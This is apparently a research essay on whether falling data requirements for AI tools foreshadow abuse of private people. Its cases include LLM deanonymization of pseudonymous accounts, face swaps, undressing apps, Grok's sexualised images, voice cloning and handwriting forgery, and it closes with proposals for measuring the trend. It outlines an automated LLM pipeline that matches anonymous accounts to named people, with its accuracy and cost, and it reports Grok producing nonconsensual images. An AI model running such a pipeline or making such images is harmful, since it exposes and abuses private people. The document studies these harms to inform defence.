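Personal facts can also reveal who wrote something. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which language models inferred a person's location, occupation and income from their posts. In one 2025 study, Du and colleagues reported 85% to 92% accuracy at extracting personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts, but they had to search LinkedIn by hand to connect those attributes to a name.

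Lermen and colleagues automated the whole process. A language model summarises what an account reveals about its owner, and a second program turns the summary into numbers so that it can quickly find similar profiles. Another model reads the most similar profiles and picks a match. The software then assigns the match a confidence score and gives no answer if the score is below a chosen threshold. *Precision* is the share of its answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of findable people it correctly identifies. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall.

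They tested this on accounts whose owners they already knew, after removing names and links or splitting one person's posts into two profiles:

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Recall with an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn member's account on the technology forum Hacker News | About 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit users' comments before and after a gap of a year | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |
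| Match Reddit users by the films they discuss in different groups | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The first result varied with the settings, and a separate test with the same number of candidates gave 33%. Recall is also likely to be lower for people trying to hide. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they may have been unusually open about themselves in their comments.

In the film test, the software identified more users when it had more data. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Nearly half of the users had only one film in common, so most were still fairly safe. If a future model could identify people from two films as often as this one does from ten or more, many more people would be exposed. A fall in the amount of data needed for identification could therefore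 warn of wider misuse.

A single document is sometimes enough to identify a person. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues took the interviews of 33 scientists who discussed their past research and gave them to software with web access. Using one transcript per person, it named nine correctly, by the researchers' own judgement, and two incorrectly. Scientists are easy to identify this way because they publish papers about the projects they describe. In a test on Hacker News profiles, similar software identified 226 of 338 people at 90% precision, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

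Whether the data requirement has fallen, or only the cost, depends on what the software is compared with. The requirement for automated identification has fallen a great deal, since the older method got almost nowhere with the same accounts. But a skilled investigator could always have used the same clues, given several hours. Lermen and colleagues therefore attribute the threat mainly to lower cost, because high cost used to limit such efforts to high-value targets, though an abusive ex-partner who suspects that a particular account belongs to the victim might have spent those hours anyway.

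These experiments show that software can identify ordinary people, but they don't document harm to anyone as a result. Lermen and colleagues avoided testing their method on truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts for ethical reasons.

The people at risk aren't only those who write under a pseudonym. In the main tests, the right answer was always among the candidates, which a real attacker can't count on. Let $\pi$ be the share of searches for which the right person is among the candidates. Of those searches, let $t$ be the share that find the right person and $m$ the share that name someone else. Let $f$ be the share of the remaining searches that still produce a name. Then

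$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi m + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose that $t$ is 45% and that $m$ and $f$ are both 0.5%. If the right person is always among the candidates, precision is 99%. If the right person is among them in only one search in 100, precision drops to 47%, and a careless attacker would attribute writing to many people who had nothing to do with it. A careful attacker can raise the threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimate that software could still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 had a match.

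## What the cases show together

The six cases cover seven kinds of misuse, counting identifying a writer and phishing separately because they have little in common. The table below gives approximate dates for five stages, from the first laboratory result to the first published count that included private people.

| Misuse | Data requirement | Laboratory result | Public code | Easy tool | First sign of private targets | First count that included them |
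|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap videos | 250 to several thousand pictures; by 2023 sometimes one, for rough results | No clear date | December 2017 | January 2018 | January 2018 | 2024, on a site with a rule against them |
| Undressing tools | One photograph | 2014, for the general method | Summer 2019 | June 2019 | July 2019 | October 2020 |
| Grok on X | One photograph | No clear date | None | By May 2025 | By January 2026 | January 2026 |
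| Fine-tuned image models | About 20 photographs | August 2022 | Autumn 2022 | November 2022 | Late 2023 | None |
| Voice cloning | 20 hours of speech, then five seconds (2018) and three (2023) | 2018 | No clear date | About 2023 | March 2023, in an official warning | None |
| Tailored phishing | One or two facts throughout | No clear date | No clear date | No clear date | Decades ago | None |
| Identifying a writer | Sometimes one document | 2025 to 2026 | None known | None known | None known | None |

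Undressing tools have the earliest date because DeepNude used a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer dates that idea to 2014. For four of the seven misuses, nobody seems to have counted the private people affected, so warning time for those misuses can only be measured up to a news story or an official alert.

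### Warning times from two days to six and a half years

The start and end of the warning time are both matters of judgment. The fall in the data requirement could date from a research paper or from the first tool an ordinary person could use. The harm could be considered measurable when a journalist finds a victim or when somebody publishes a count.

| Misuse | Starting point | Time to first sign of private targets | Time to first count |
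|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap videos | Reddit forum, November 2017 | 12 weeks | Almost 7 years |
| Face-swap videos | Easy app, January 2018 | Under 2 weeks | Almost 7 years |
| Face-swap videos | Laboratory result with one frame, 2019 | Private targets came first, by about a year or more | About 5 years |
| Undressing tools | General method, 2014 | About 5 years | About 6 years |
| Undressing tools | DeepNude, June 2019 | 1 to 4 months | 16 months |
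| Fine-tuned image models | Research papers, August 2022 | Over a year | No count |
| Voice cloning | Rough copies from five seconds, 2018 | Over 4 years | No count |
| Voice cloning | Close copies from three seconds, January 2023 | 2 months | No count |
| Grok on X | DeepNude, June 2019 | 6½ years, to the surge | 6½ years |
| Grok on X | Image-editing feature, 29 December 2025 | 2 days, to the surge | 1 week |

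For Grok, the longest warning time is more than a thousand times the shortest. Someone could therefore make the data requirement look like a good early warning by measuring from the laboratory to the first count, or useless by measuring from the app to the first news story.

An early starting point gives a longer warning but also more false alarms. Ajder and colleagues counted the research papers that mentioned generative adversarial networks in their titles or abstracts, and found three in 2014, 469 in 2017 and a projected 1,207 in 2019. Anyone who expected wide abuse from the 2014 idea would have been right five years later, but by the same reasoning they would have expected it from hundreds of other papers, most of which did not lead to it.

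Counting the warning period from the first easy-to-use tool avoids most of those false alarms, but it cuts the warning to a few months for undressing tools and to days for face swaps. It also credits the falling data requirement with a warning that comes in large part from ease of use, since an observer who waits for an easy tool is tracking both.

### Handwriting and election deepfakes

All seven misuses attracted attention because people knew or feared they were harmful. A fair test should also include a technology whose data requirement fell without widespread harm afterward, and handwriting is a good candidate.

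*Spatio-Temporal Handwriting Imitation* (Mayr, Stumpf and colleagues, 2020) used a sample of a person's handwriting to generate new text in the same hand, with a good chance that people would see no difference. The fakes also partly fooled a program that identifies writers. In January 2024, researchers in Abu Dhabi said they could imitate a person's handwriting from a few paragraphs, according to The Star's *AI can convincingly mimic a person’s handwriting style, researchers say* (2024). *Zero-Shot Paragraph-level Handwriting Imitation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) came with code released that year, partly to help others build defences. By 2026 a single sample was enough, according to *InkShield* (2026), a paper on protecting handwriting from imitation.

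The developers warned of forged wills and contracts, and *InkShield* illustrates the danger with a made-up recommendation letter in a professor's handwriting. No wave of such forgeries seems to have followed, but nobody seems to have counted them, so handwriting can be classed only provisionally as a false alarm.

Handwriting copied from one sample may not be good enough. When *InkShield* tested such copies on two programs that identify writers, the programs ranked the imitated person among the five most likely writers only 37% of the time. Forgers also have little to gain, because few payments depend on handwriting and many countries require witnesses for a typical will. And strangers can't get a sample from most people, who post far more pictures of their faces than of their handwriting. Relatives and colleagues may have plenty of samples, but they could already copy the handwriting themselves.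 So most people are exposed when a misuse needs only one photograph, but probably few are when it needs one handwritten page.

Election deepfakes are a better-known false alarm but a worse test. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes largely failed to appear that year. A much-discussed fake of Joe Biden came from a political consultant who said he wanted to raise alarms about AI. The Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 during the French and European elections, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*.

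Falling data requirements gave no reason to expect more deepfakes of national politicians, whose hours of speeches online already met the old, higher requirement. Deepfakes had also become cheaper, easier to make and more realistic, yet the feared wave of them still didn't come. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that technology is neither the problem nor the solution.

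### How often the data requirement gave the right warning

The next table compares what someone who watched only the data requirement would have expected with what happened.

| Misuse | Expected from the data requirement | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing tools | Mostly private targets | Mostly private targets, within months | Right |
| Face-swap videos | Few private targets until the requirement fell | Mostly celebrities in public videos, but some private targets from the first winter | Half right |
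| Grok on X | Mostly private targets, with no reason for a surge in 2025 | Mostly private targets, and a sudden surge | Right about who, wrong about when |
| Fine-tuned image models | A substantial share of private people | Mostly celebrities in the models people shared | Apparent false alarm |
| Voice cloning | Many ordinary people imitated | Probably a few hundred known cases a year at most | Undecided |
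| Tailored phishing | No change | Attacks on ordinary staff became far cheaper | Missed |
| Identifying a writer | Misuse against ordinary writers | No documented victims yet | Too early |
| Handwriting | Forgeries in ordinary people's handwriting | No known wave | Probable false alarm |

Undressing tools are the only clear success, and other readers might score the rest differently. For example, they might count voice cloning as a success if they believe that most calls from people posing as relatives now use cloned voices, or as a false alarm if they trust the flat complaint figures. The table also leaves out investment fraud that uses famous people's voices, which harms many private people and hardly depends on how much speech a tool needs.

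The amount of data a misuse required was a better predictor of who would be targeted than of when. But even where it predicted the victims correctly, they might have been targeted for some other reason.

### Undressing tools and face swaps in the summer of 2019

The free Telegram bot differed from a typical face-swap program in price, skill, equipment and waiting time as well as data. The websites that made face swaps to order are a closer comparison. Like the bot's users, their customers uploaded pictures and waited, and needed no programming skill or powerful computer.

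The services don't differ much in price either. Ajder and colleagues found face-swap videos for as little as $2.99, while DeepNude charged $50 to remove its large watermark. The bot was free but added a watermark unless users paid. The largest remaining differences are the number of photographs needed (250 or one) and the time taken (two days or minutes). The data requirement probably mattered a great deal if customers of the face-swap sites mostly uploaded pictures of celebrities, and much less if they mostly uploaded pictures of people they knew. Nobody seems to have counted those orders, and the 99% figure for entertainers comes from videos on public sites.

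The bot also had no human maker who could refuse a job. One face-swap maker told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he turned down personal requests because the videos could spread through a school or workplace and scar someone's life, though many other makers accepted such requests.

Motive clearly affected who was targeted. Ajder and colleagues also examined 14 YouTube channels that posted face swaps without sexual content. Men were 61% of the people in those videos and politicians 12%, while everyone in the pornographic videos was a woman and almost all were entertainers. A face swap needs as many photographs of a man as of a woman, so the data requirement can't explain this difference. (DeepNude is an exception, because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women and it didn't work on men.)

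In 2024, known sexual deepfakes of politicians far outnumbered viral political ones. The American Sunlight Project, which Ding and colleagues cite, found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress that year, 25 of them women. Viral election deepfakes in Britain, France and the EU numbered fewer than 30. These counts cover different countries, and the second leaves out fakes that few people saw. Still, politicians in all these places had plenty of footage online, so people's motives probably explain much of the gap.

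### One photograph in 2019 and in 2026

The Telegram bot and Grok both needed one photograph, so the amount of data required cannot explain any difference between them. During the surge, Grok posted over 700 times as many sexualised pictures a day as the bot's users had posted in its public channels.

The number of potential users could explain all of this. The bot's channels had about 101,000 members and received 2.7 pictures a day per thousand members. X had more than 500 million users, so Grok posted at most 0.4 a day per thousand users. The bot's members had joined because they wanted such pictures, so they would have made more per person. But the comparison shows that abuse can grow several hundredfold when a tool reaches a much larger audience, even if a smaller share of that audience misuses it.

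Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, gave Conger and colleagues a similar explanation, saying that earlier undressing tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Weaker safeguards may also have contributed, but price is a poor explanation, because the bot was free too.

Abuse also grew unevenly while the bot stayed much the same. Ajder and colleagues found that one of its public channels held 9,186 pictures in March 2020 and 24,168 in July. Membership of the main channel rose by no more than about a fifth in that time. People stuck at home in the first months of the pandemic may have used the bot more, or a few members may have posted most of the pictures. The data requirement, price and computing power do not explain the increase.

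### Twenty photographs and famous faces

The fine-tuned models people share are only weak evidence that a moderately low data requirement isn't enough to shift abuse towards private people. Frequent uploaders account for most of these models, which makes them a poor guide to all the models people make. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai, and one user had uploaded 975. About half of the users had uploaded only one, so the rest accounted for 96% of the models.

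Prolific uploaders have good reason to pick famous faces, so a count of models by people who uploaded only one might show a different mix of faces. That count would still leave out everyone who never uploaded anything.

4chan's Adult Requests board offers a better test of whether price and computing power keep abuse focused on celebrities. Cui and colleagues report that making a video through one family of models costs about 17 times as much as making an image, and that the video models people run at home can need three times as much graphics memory. But a video needed only one photograph of the target, instead of the 20 or so used for many celebrity images. Celebrities appeared less often in videos than in images, so private targets made up a larger share, the opposite of what we would expect if price and computing power kept abuse focused on the famous.

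This is some of the best evidence that data matters independently of cost. But the gap is only seven percentage points, and the person who requested a video often didn't make it, so they may not have paid anything.

The people making the fakes were almost as willing to depict non-celebrities as celebrities. Requests for celebrities received a response 25% of the time, and requests for other people 22%. Non-celebrities accounted for 72% of the requests that received a response, but only 56% of all the sexual material on the board, so much of the celebrity material must have been posted without a request. People who wanted an audience seem to have chosen famous targets, while most requests were for people who weren't famous. Both groups used the same board in the same weeks, which again points to motive as the reason for the difference.

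### Better reporting

Private people may also seem to be more common targets now because researchers got better at finding them. The 2019 census matched names against a database of notable people. Later studies classified faces and requests, and researchers surveyed teenagers directly. Each of these changes would have raised the share of known victims who were private people, even if the real share had stayed the same.

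Cui and colleagues found fakes of one celebrity in 38 separate threads, while fakes of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared. A researcher who looked at only a few threads would probably find the celebrity and miss most of the private people.

Publicity can also lead people to see deepfakes where there are none. Some people in Gabon believed that a strange-looking New Year's address by President Ali Bongo was fake, and soldiers cited its odd appearance when they attempted a coup a week later. According to Ajder and colleagues, forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. Relatives who report a cloned voice may be making a similar mistake.

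Better reporting can't explain the Grok surge, though, because Conger and colleagues used the same company's data for their counts before and after the surge began. But no comparable series exists for the mix of targets, so better reporting could explain part of the apparent shift from celebrities to private people.

### A cause, a necessary condition or a by-product

Users were already asking for face swaps of classmates and ex-girlfriends in January 2018, when the software needed hundreds of pictures. Cui and colleagues call progress in image and video generation "a necessary condition" for the move towards private targets, which is too strong if it means that private people were safe before that progress.

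Older methods had reached private people before that. IBTimes UK describes a long-standing practice of swapping faces in pornographic photographs and of finding performers who looked like a friend or former partner. Engadget notes that some revenge porn sites had already been matching people with lookalike performers by hand. For still images, people skilled at photo editing had only ever needed one picture to make a fake nude, and DeepNude let people without that skill do the same.

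The older methods also affect what a fall in the data requirement means, because a new tool may need less data than earlier software but no less than a patient human forger. Good impersonators have always been able to copy a voice after hearing it for a while, and investigators could identify an anonymous writer from a few clues. In such cases, the fall mostly indicates that a program can now do skilled work with little material, and the resulting harm may come from the saved labour.

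The case that a low data requirement is necessary is much stronger for abuse on a mass scale, because few users of the Telegram bot or X would have collected 20 or more pictures for each fake. It is not sufficient, since more than six years passed between DeepNude and the Grok surge. Ding and colleagues list 11 kinds of technology that support this abuse, and only three create the images. The others include search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors.

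The falling requirement may just be a by-product of general progress. Pretraining on more data about other people reduces the amount needed about the target, but it also makes fakes more realistic and saves the work of collecting pictures. Many other measures rose before the harm did. One face-swap project on GitHub, a site for sharing software, gained about 20,000 "stars", or bookmarks from users, between its first upload in December 2017 and July 2019, so its star count would also have looked like an early warning.

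A by-product can still be a useful indicator. A falling barometer helps people predict storms although it doesn't cause them. But if the data requirement were only a by-product, making photographs harder to collect would do little to prevent the harm.

The evidence suggests that falling data requirements play a limited causal role in how widely a misuse spreads. On the 4chan board, the preference for celebrities was weaker where fewer pictures were needed, although ready-made adapters also saved work. Low data requirements seem to make mass abuse of private people possible, but distribution and motive have more influence on when it happens and whom people target.

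### The bias from starting with known harms

When a history of misuse begins with known victims, any earlier technical change tends to look like a warning. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, studied this problem in research on sudden collapses, such as the death of a coral reef. They simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance and found that common warning statistics gave too many false positives. Selecting systems because they had collapsed was enough to make a warning more likely to appear.

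The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a mistake in court, where a prosecutor confuses the chance of finding certain evidence if the defendant is guilty with the chance that the defendant is guilty given that evidence. The same mistake here would be to find that data requirements usually fell before harm spread and conclude that harm usually spreads after data requirements fall.

Suppose that researchers could follow 100 technologies for imitating people, and that 10 of them eventually led to wide harm. The data requirement fell in nine of those 10, but also in 51 of the 90 that did no wide harm:

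| | Wide harm | No wide harm | Share with wide harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement fell | 9 | 51 | 15% |
| Requirement did not fall | 1 | 39 | 2.5% |

Data requirements would fall before nine of the 10 harmful technologies spread, but 85% of all such falls would be false alarms. The indicator would still be useful, because wide harm would be six times as likely after a fall as without one. Someone who studied only the 10 harmful technologies couldn't calculate either the 85% or the sixfold difference, and might call the indicator 90% reliable.

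The true rate of abuse is unknown because researchers write papers about tools that people abuse, while a harmless tool that can copy someone's whistling or walk from a single clip attracts little attention. The handwriting case helps correct this bias, but one example can't establish a rate. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with repeated trials avoid the problem entirely, but nobody could ethically release 50 imitation tools to see which ones people abuse.

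Six cases would prove little even if they were an unbiased sample and the indicator had been right in all of them. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would still run from 54% to 100%. That calculation also treats the cases as independent, which they aren't. Grok and the undressing websites did much the same thing to the same kind of photograph. One company produced the main 2019 and 2020 counts for both face swaps and undressing tools, so a flaw in its methods could affect both cases.

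Undetected misuse could also explain every case where data requirements fell but misuse didn't seem to spread. People may be training models of classmates in private, and callers may be cloning grandchildren's voices without anyone noticing. Some of these explanations are probably true, but accepting them for every failed prediction would make the hypothesis impossible to disprove.

A prediction can still be made about the identification of anonymous writers, because there are laboratory results but no known victims. If data is the main limit, the first victims should be people who have written a great deal, followed by people with only a few posts as the amount of text needed falls. If victims with long and short posting histories appear together as the price falls, the data hypothesis fails this test.

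## How data requirements and victims could be measured

A proper test of the data hypothesis needs records of both how much data the tools require and whom people use them against. In 2020, Tucker and colleagues knew of no record of how data efficiency had changed over time, and nobody seems to have since compiled one for tools that imitate people.

The closest attempt to measure falling data requirements is *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021), which studied systems that learn by trial and error. It used published training curves to compare how many samples different algorithms needed to reach the same performance. On Atari video games, efficiency doubled about every 10 to 18 months. The samples were moves in a game, but the same method would work for recordings of a person's voice or face.

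Other records measure related quantities. The research institute Epoch AI tracks how much less computing power a given capability takes over time (*AI software progress*). *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training methods by how much data a reference method would need to match each of them. If a new method did as well with 20 photographs as an old one with 60, it would be three times as data-efficient, but that ratio doesn't show how many people have 20 photographs online. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that American adults identify AI images from early versions of one popular generator about 71% of the time, and those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. These figures reflect image quality, not how much data a tool needs to depict a particular person.

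### What counts as close enough

Voices are the easiest place to start, because two research teams have already used nearly the same test, in which listeners hear two recordings and judge whether the same person is speaking. Barrington and colleagues tested 304 listeners on the voices of 220 ordinary people. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures, including some artificial blends of two voices.

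| Share of answers that were "same person" | Barrington and colleagues (typical listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A genuine recording and a clone | 83% | 59% |
| Genuine recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Suppose the record required 80% of listeners to accept a clone. The clones in one study would pass and those in the other would fail, but so would the genuine recordings in that other study. It would be better to put clones on a scale where 0 means no more convincing than a different person and 1 means as convincing as a genuine recording:

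$$f(d) = \frac{A_{\text{clone}}(d) - A_{\text{other}}}{A_{\text{genuine}} - A_{\text{other}}}$$

$A_{\text{clone}}(d)$ is the share of listeners who accept a clone made from $d$ seconds of speech, and the other two terms are the shares for genuine recordings and for different people. On this scale, the clones score 0.81 in the older study and 0.77 in the newer one. The scores may be close partly by luck, since the speakers, recordings and software all differed. Any threshold on the scale is somewhat arbitrary, so the record could list the data requirement at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and use the same thresholds every year.

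Software can't yet replace the listeners. Tang and Groh tried 11 speech models, and the best accounted for 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgments. When the software gave clones and genuine recordings the same high rating for similarity to the speaker, listeners were less likely to agree with the rating for the clones. Software could still save money by finding roughly where the curve crosses the threshold, so that people only have to judge the clones near that point.

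The measured data requirement also depends on who listens. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) cites a test in which people distinguished recordings of their own voice from synthetic copies with 87% accuracy. Strangers may therefore accept a clone that a speaker's mother would reject. For fraud that imitates relatives, researchers should recruit pairs of family members and publish a separate data requirement for them.

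### Reading a requirement off the curve

*MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) gives listeners' ratings of similarity, out of 5, for clones made from four lengths of speech:

| Seconds of speech | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3.87 | 3.94 | 4.02 | 4.03 |

If the threshold is 4.0, the curve crosses it between four and six seconds. The rating is 0.06 below the threshold at four seconds and rises by 0.08 over the next two seconds, so a straight line between the points gives a requirement of 5.5 seconds. Lowering the threshold slightly, to 3.9, nearly halves the requirement, to 2.9 seconds, because the curve is so flat.

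The ratings also have a margin of error of about 0.1. The requirement at 4.0 would be about three seconds if all the ratings were too low by that margin, but even eight seconds wouldn't be enough if they were all too high by it. Collecting 25 times as many ratings would shrink the margin to about 0.02 and put the requirement between roughly five and six seconds. With the larger margin, a reported fall from six seconds to four could be pure chance, so the record should include the whole curve and its margins along with the requirement.

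More speech can also make a clone worse. In tests of a Turkish system, *Alania-2* (2026) found that similarity to the speaker's voice rose until the sample was 20 to 30 seconds long. With 60 seconds, the system got almost half the text wrong. A clone should therefore count as a success only if listeners can both recognise the voice and understand the words. The same tests showed that the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording worked better than the first 20. An attacker can choose the best part, so a test that always uses the opening will overstate how much speech an attacker needs.

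Developers' own figures are hard to compare. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that similarity levels off at about four seconds of audio. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models and found that most of the gain came in the first 8 to 12 seconds. These tests used different recordings and automatic scores, and a clone may become good enough before or after the curve levels off.

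### Which tools and whose voices

The record should have separate series for research systems, open models and consumer products. A laboratory result gives the earliest warning, but the public may never get the system. Anyone with enough skill can run an open model without a company's safeguards, while a consumer product needs little skill but may refuse some requests. Comparing the dates when each group reached the same data requirement would show how long a capability takes to spread.

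Each series should report the lowest data requirement found by testing several products. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, gave three commercial services the same speech samples of about 20 seconds. Listeners rated the clones from two of the services much closer to the original speakers than those from the third. A product's minimum upload length is a poor substitute for a test because the company could raise it without changing what the model can do.

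Jin and colleagues found that background noise barely affected how accurately about half of the voice-cloning models spoke the text, but every model produced worse copies when other people were talking in the sample. Cloning a voice may therefore require much less audio from a studio recording than from a video of a birthday party. A useful test would include both kinds of recording, and surveys of what people post would have to distinguish between them.

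A requirement measured in English may not hold for other languages. Tang and Groh used only American English. The four-second study found that similarity fell slightly when the clone spoke a different language from the sample, which could matter for families who speak one language at home and post videos in another. Jin and colleagues included English, Mandarin and French. A worldwide record would need many more languages, especially those with little speech available for pretraining.

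An average can mislead when speakers' accents differ. Yang and colleagues cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Overall, 67 listeners rated the clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals. The automatic scores showed no such difference after the researchers adjusted for variation among each speaker's own recordings. The clones were also easier to understand than the originals, especially when the speaker had a heavy accent, so the software may have weakened the accents. If so, a longer recording might not improve the clone, and a relative might notice the change more readily than these listeners, none of whom came from the speakers' dialect regions.

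Barrington and colleagues found that listeners accepted pairs of men's recordings more often than pairs of women's, with no clear effect of the speaker's age. But their analysis combined clones with genuine recordings, so it doesn't show that men are easier to clone. Calculating $f(d)$ separately for each group would help to show whether they are. For queer and transgender voices, even the direction of the difference can depend on which software scores the clones. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a system's clones of these voices scored better than its other clones on one automatic measure, worse on another, and no differently on a third.

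Groups also have to be large enough. Several accent groups in the study by Jin and colleagues contained only one speaker, and one person can't represent all speakers from Wales or New Zealand. Tang and Groh balanced their speakers by sex, age and five varieties of American English, but all of them were public figures. Recruiting volunteers, as Barrington and colleagues did, and balancing them in the same way would give a better sample of the people whose risk is being measured.

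Such a study seems feasible. Suppose researchers cloned the voices of 200 volunteers with each of 10 tools, using five lengths of speech, and collected 10 judgments of each clone. They would need 100,000 judgments, fewer than Tang and Groh collected. Each point on a tool's curve would rest on 2,000 judgments, with a margin of error of a little over two percentage points, or more if some voices are much easier to copy than others. Listeners may become more suspicious over time, so each year's test should include some clones from earlier years.

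### Counting the victims

No single source can measure the target mix. Each misses some people, and each can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to abuse:

| Source | Whom it tends to miss | What could change the count when abuse hasn't changed |
|---|---|---|
| Helplines | People who never learn of the fake, and famous people who call a lawyer instead | An advertising campaign |
| Police reports | People who feel ashamed or expect no help | A new law |
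| Removal requests to platforms | People whose pictures circulate only in private chats | A simpler form |
| Repeated surveys | Public figures, who are too rare to appear in most samples | Different wording, or publicity |
| Incident databases | Private people whose cases never reach the news | Editors losing interest |

New laws can greatly affect police figures. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviews the law on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent. American federal law bans distributing such images but not creating them. A jump in British reports after 2025 could therefore come from the new offence, and comparing British and American figures would be misleading.

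Incident databases have a different problem if their editors rely on the news, because they can increasingly overrepresent famous victims as the abuse spreads. The press reports fakes of film stars because the stars are famous, but it reports fakes of pupils mainly because such cases are unusual, so it may lose interest as they become common. Suppose that 20 celebrities and 100 private people are victims in one year, and that the press reports every celebrity case and 20 of the private ones. The next year there are again 20 celebrity victims but 1,000 private ones, and the press reports the same number of each as before. The database shows an even split in both years, although the private share of victims has risen from 83% to 98%.

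Helpline records probably have the opposite bias and undercount celebrities, who have less need of helplines. If the share of victims who are private individuals rose in both helpline records and news reports, the change would be more believable than if it rose in only one.

A repeated survey is the best way to count private victims. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) offers a model, though it covers AI use rather than harm from misuse. Its October wave surveyed 2,015 American adults from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by postal address, so people can't volunteer to join. The survey also included a fictitious AI service, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to use it. A survey of victims could include a similar check, because careless answers inflate estimates of rare experiences.

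Even a good survey of 2,000 adults would detect only large changes. If 2% of adults had been victims, it would find about 40 of them, and the share would have to reach almost 3% in the next survey before the rise clearly exceeded chance. The sample would also include only about 10 public figures, if they make up 0.5% of the population. Researchers would have to follow a fixed list of public figures separately and compare the rate of victims among them with the rate in the survey.

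The survey could test the data hypothesis more directly by asking how many photographs and videos of each person were public before the abuse. If data is an important limit, early victims should have had more material online than other people, and that difference should shrink as attackers need less data. The survey should also ask who the attacker was and, in cases of fraud, whose voice or face the attacker used.

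Consistent records would also stop doubtful comparisons from spreading. Mai and colleagues, for example, repeat Cui and colleagues' unreliable comparison between 4chan and earlier studies. They also cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, which reported that AI-generated videos of such abuse increased by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025. An increase from 10 videos to about 2,650 would produce that percentage, so it is essential to publish the underlying numbers.

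### Who could run it and what the law allows

Companies that sell protection have published many of the existing counts. In 2019, two academic experts told IEEE Spectrum that a university should lead the next audit of deepfakes and submit it to peer review. One of them, Siwei Lyu, suggested that the US National Science Foundation fund it. University researchers could measure voices and ordinary portraits, but a national statistics office would be better placed to survey victims because it already handles confidential answers about crime.

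Researchers can study voices and clothed portraits with the consent of adult volunteers, but sexual images are much harder to study. In England and Wales, a researcher who made a sexual image of a real adult without consent could be committing the offence they were studying, and making such an image of a child is illegal whether or not the child exists. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test what AI systems can produce, but Mai and colleagues report that this defence isn't yet in operation. The United States has no comparable exemption.

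For now, researchers could ask a general image tool for a clothed picture of a consenting adult and check whether people who know the volunteer recognise them. This would measure the data needed for a likeness without creating anything sexual. But the results would reveal little about undressing tools, which keep the original face. Mai and colleagues warn more generally that results from legal substitutes may not hold for the real material, and suggest that authorised organisations repeat the tests once they can.

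A legally safer option is to record how many pictures each abusive service says it needs, without uploading any.

### Whether the results would help attackers

A curve showing how many seconds of speech a convincing clone takes could help a swindler decide whether a short recording is enough. It would usually help only a little, because developers already advertise that their tools need only short samples, and a swindler can try a tool and listen to the result. Mai and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their own field between describing a practice that offenders already use widely, which adds little risk, and inventing a new way to avoid detection, which could add much more.

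The details behind the curve are more sensitive than the curve. A ranking of tools by how many listeners they fool would save scammers from having to test them, and a list of the easiest voices to copy would identify particular people. Tang and Groh acknowledge that knowing which clones listeners accept could make fraudulent calls more convincing. They published their data because it could also help defenders find those clones, but they gave no advice on making clones more convincing.

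A reasonable compromise would be to publish the lowest data requirement in each group of tools, with margins of error, and give the tools' names and individual results only to vetted researchers. Outsiders would then find the work harder to check, and customers couldn't see which company had the weakest safeguards. Telling companies privately before publication would help where they want to fix the problem, but it would be counterproductive with undressing services, which profit from the abuse and could use the warning to avoid detection.

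## When to act on a falling data requirement

Even with a good record of data requirements, governments would have to decide how early to act on it. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The social control of technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that control also gets harder because people and institutions adjust to a technology while its effects are still unclear, and those with an interest in keeping it then resist controls.

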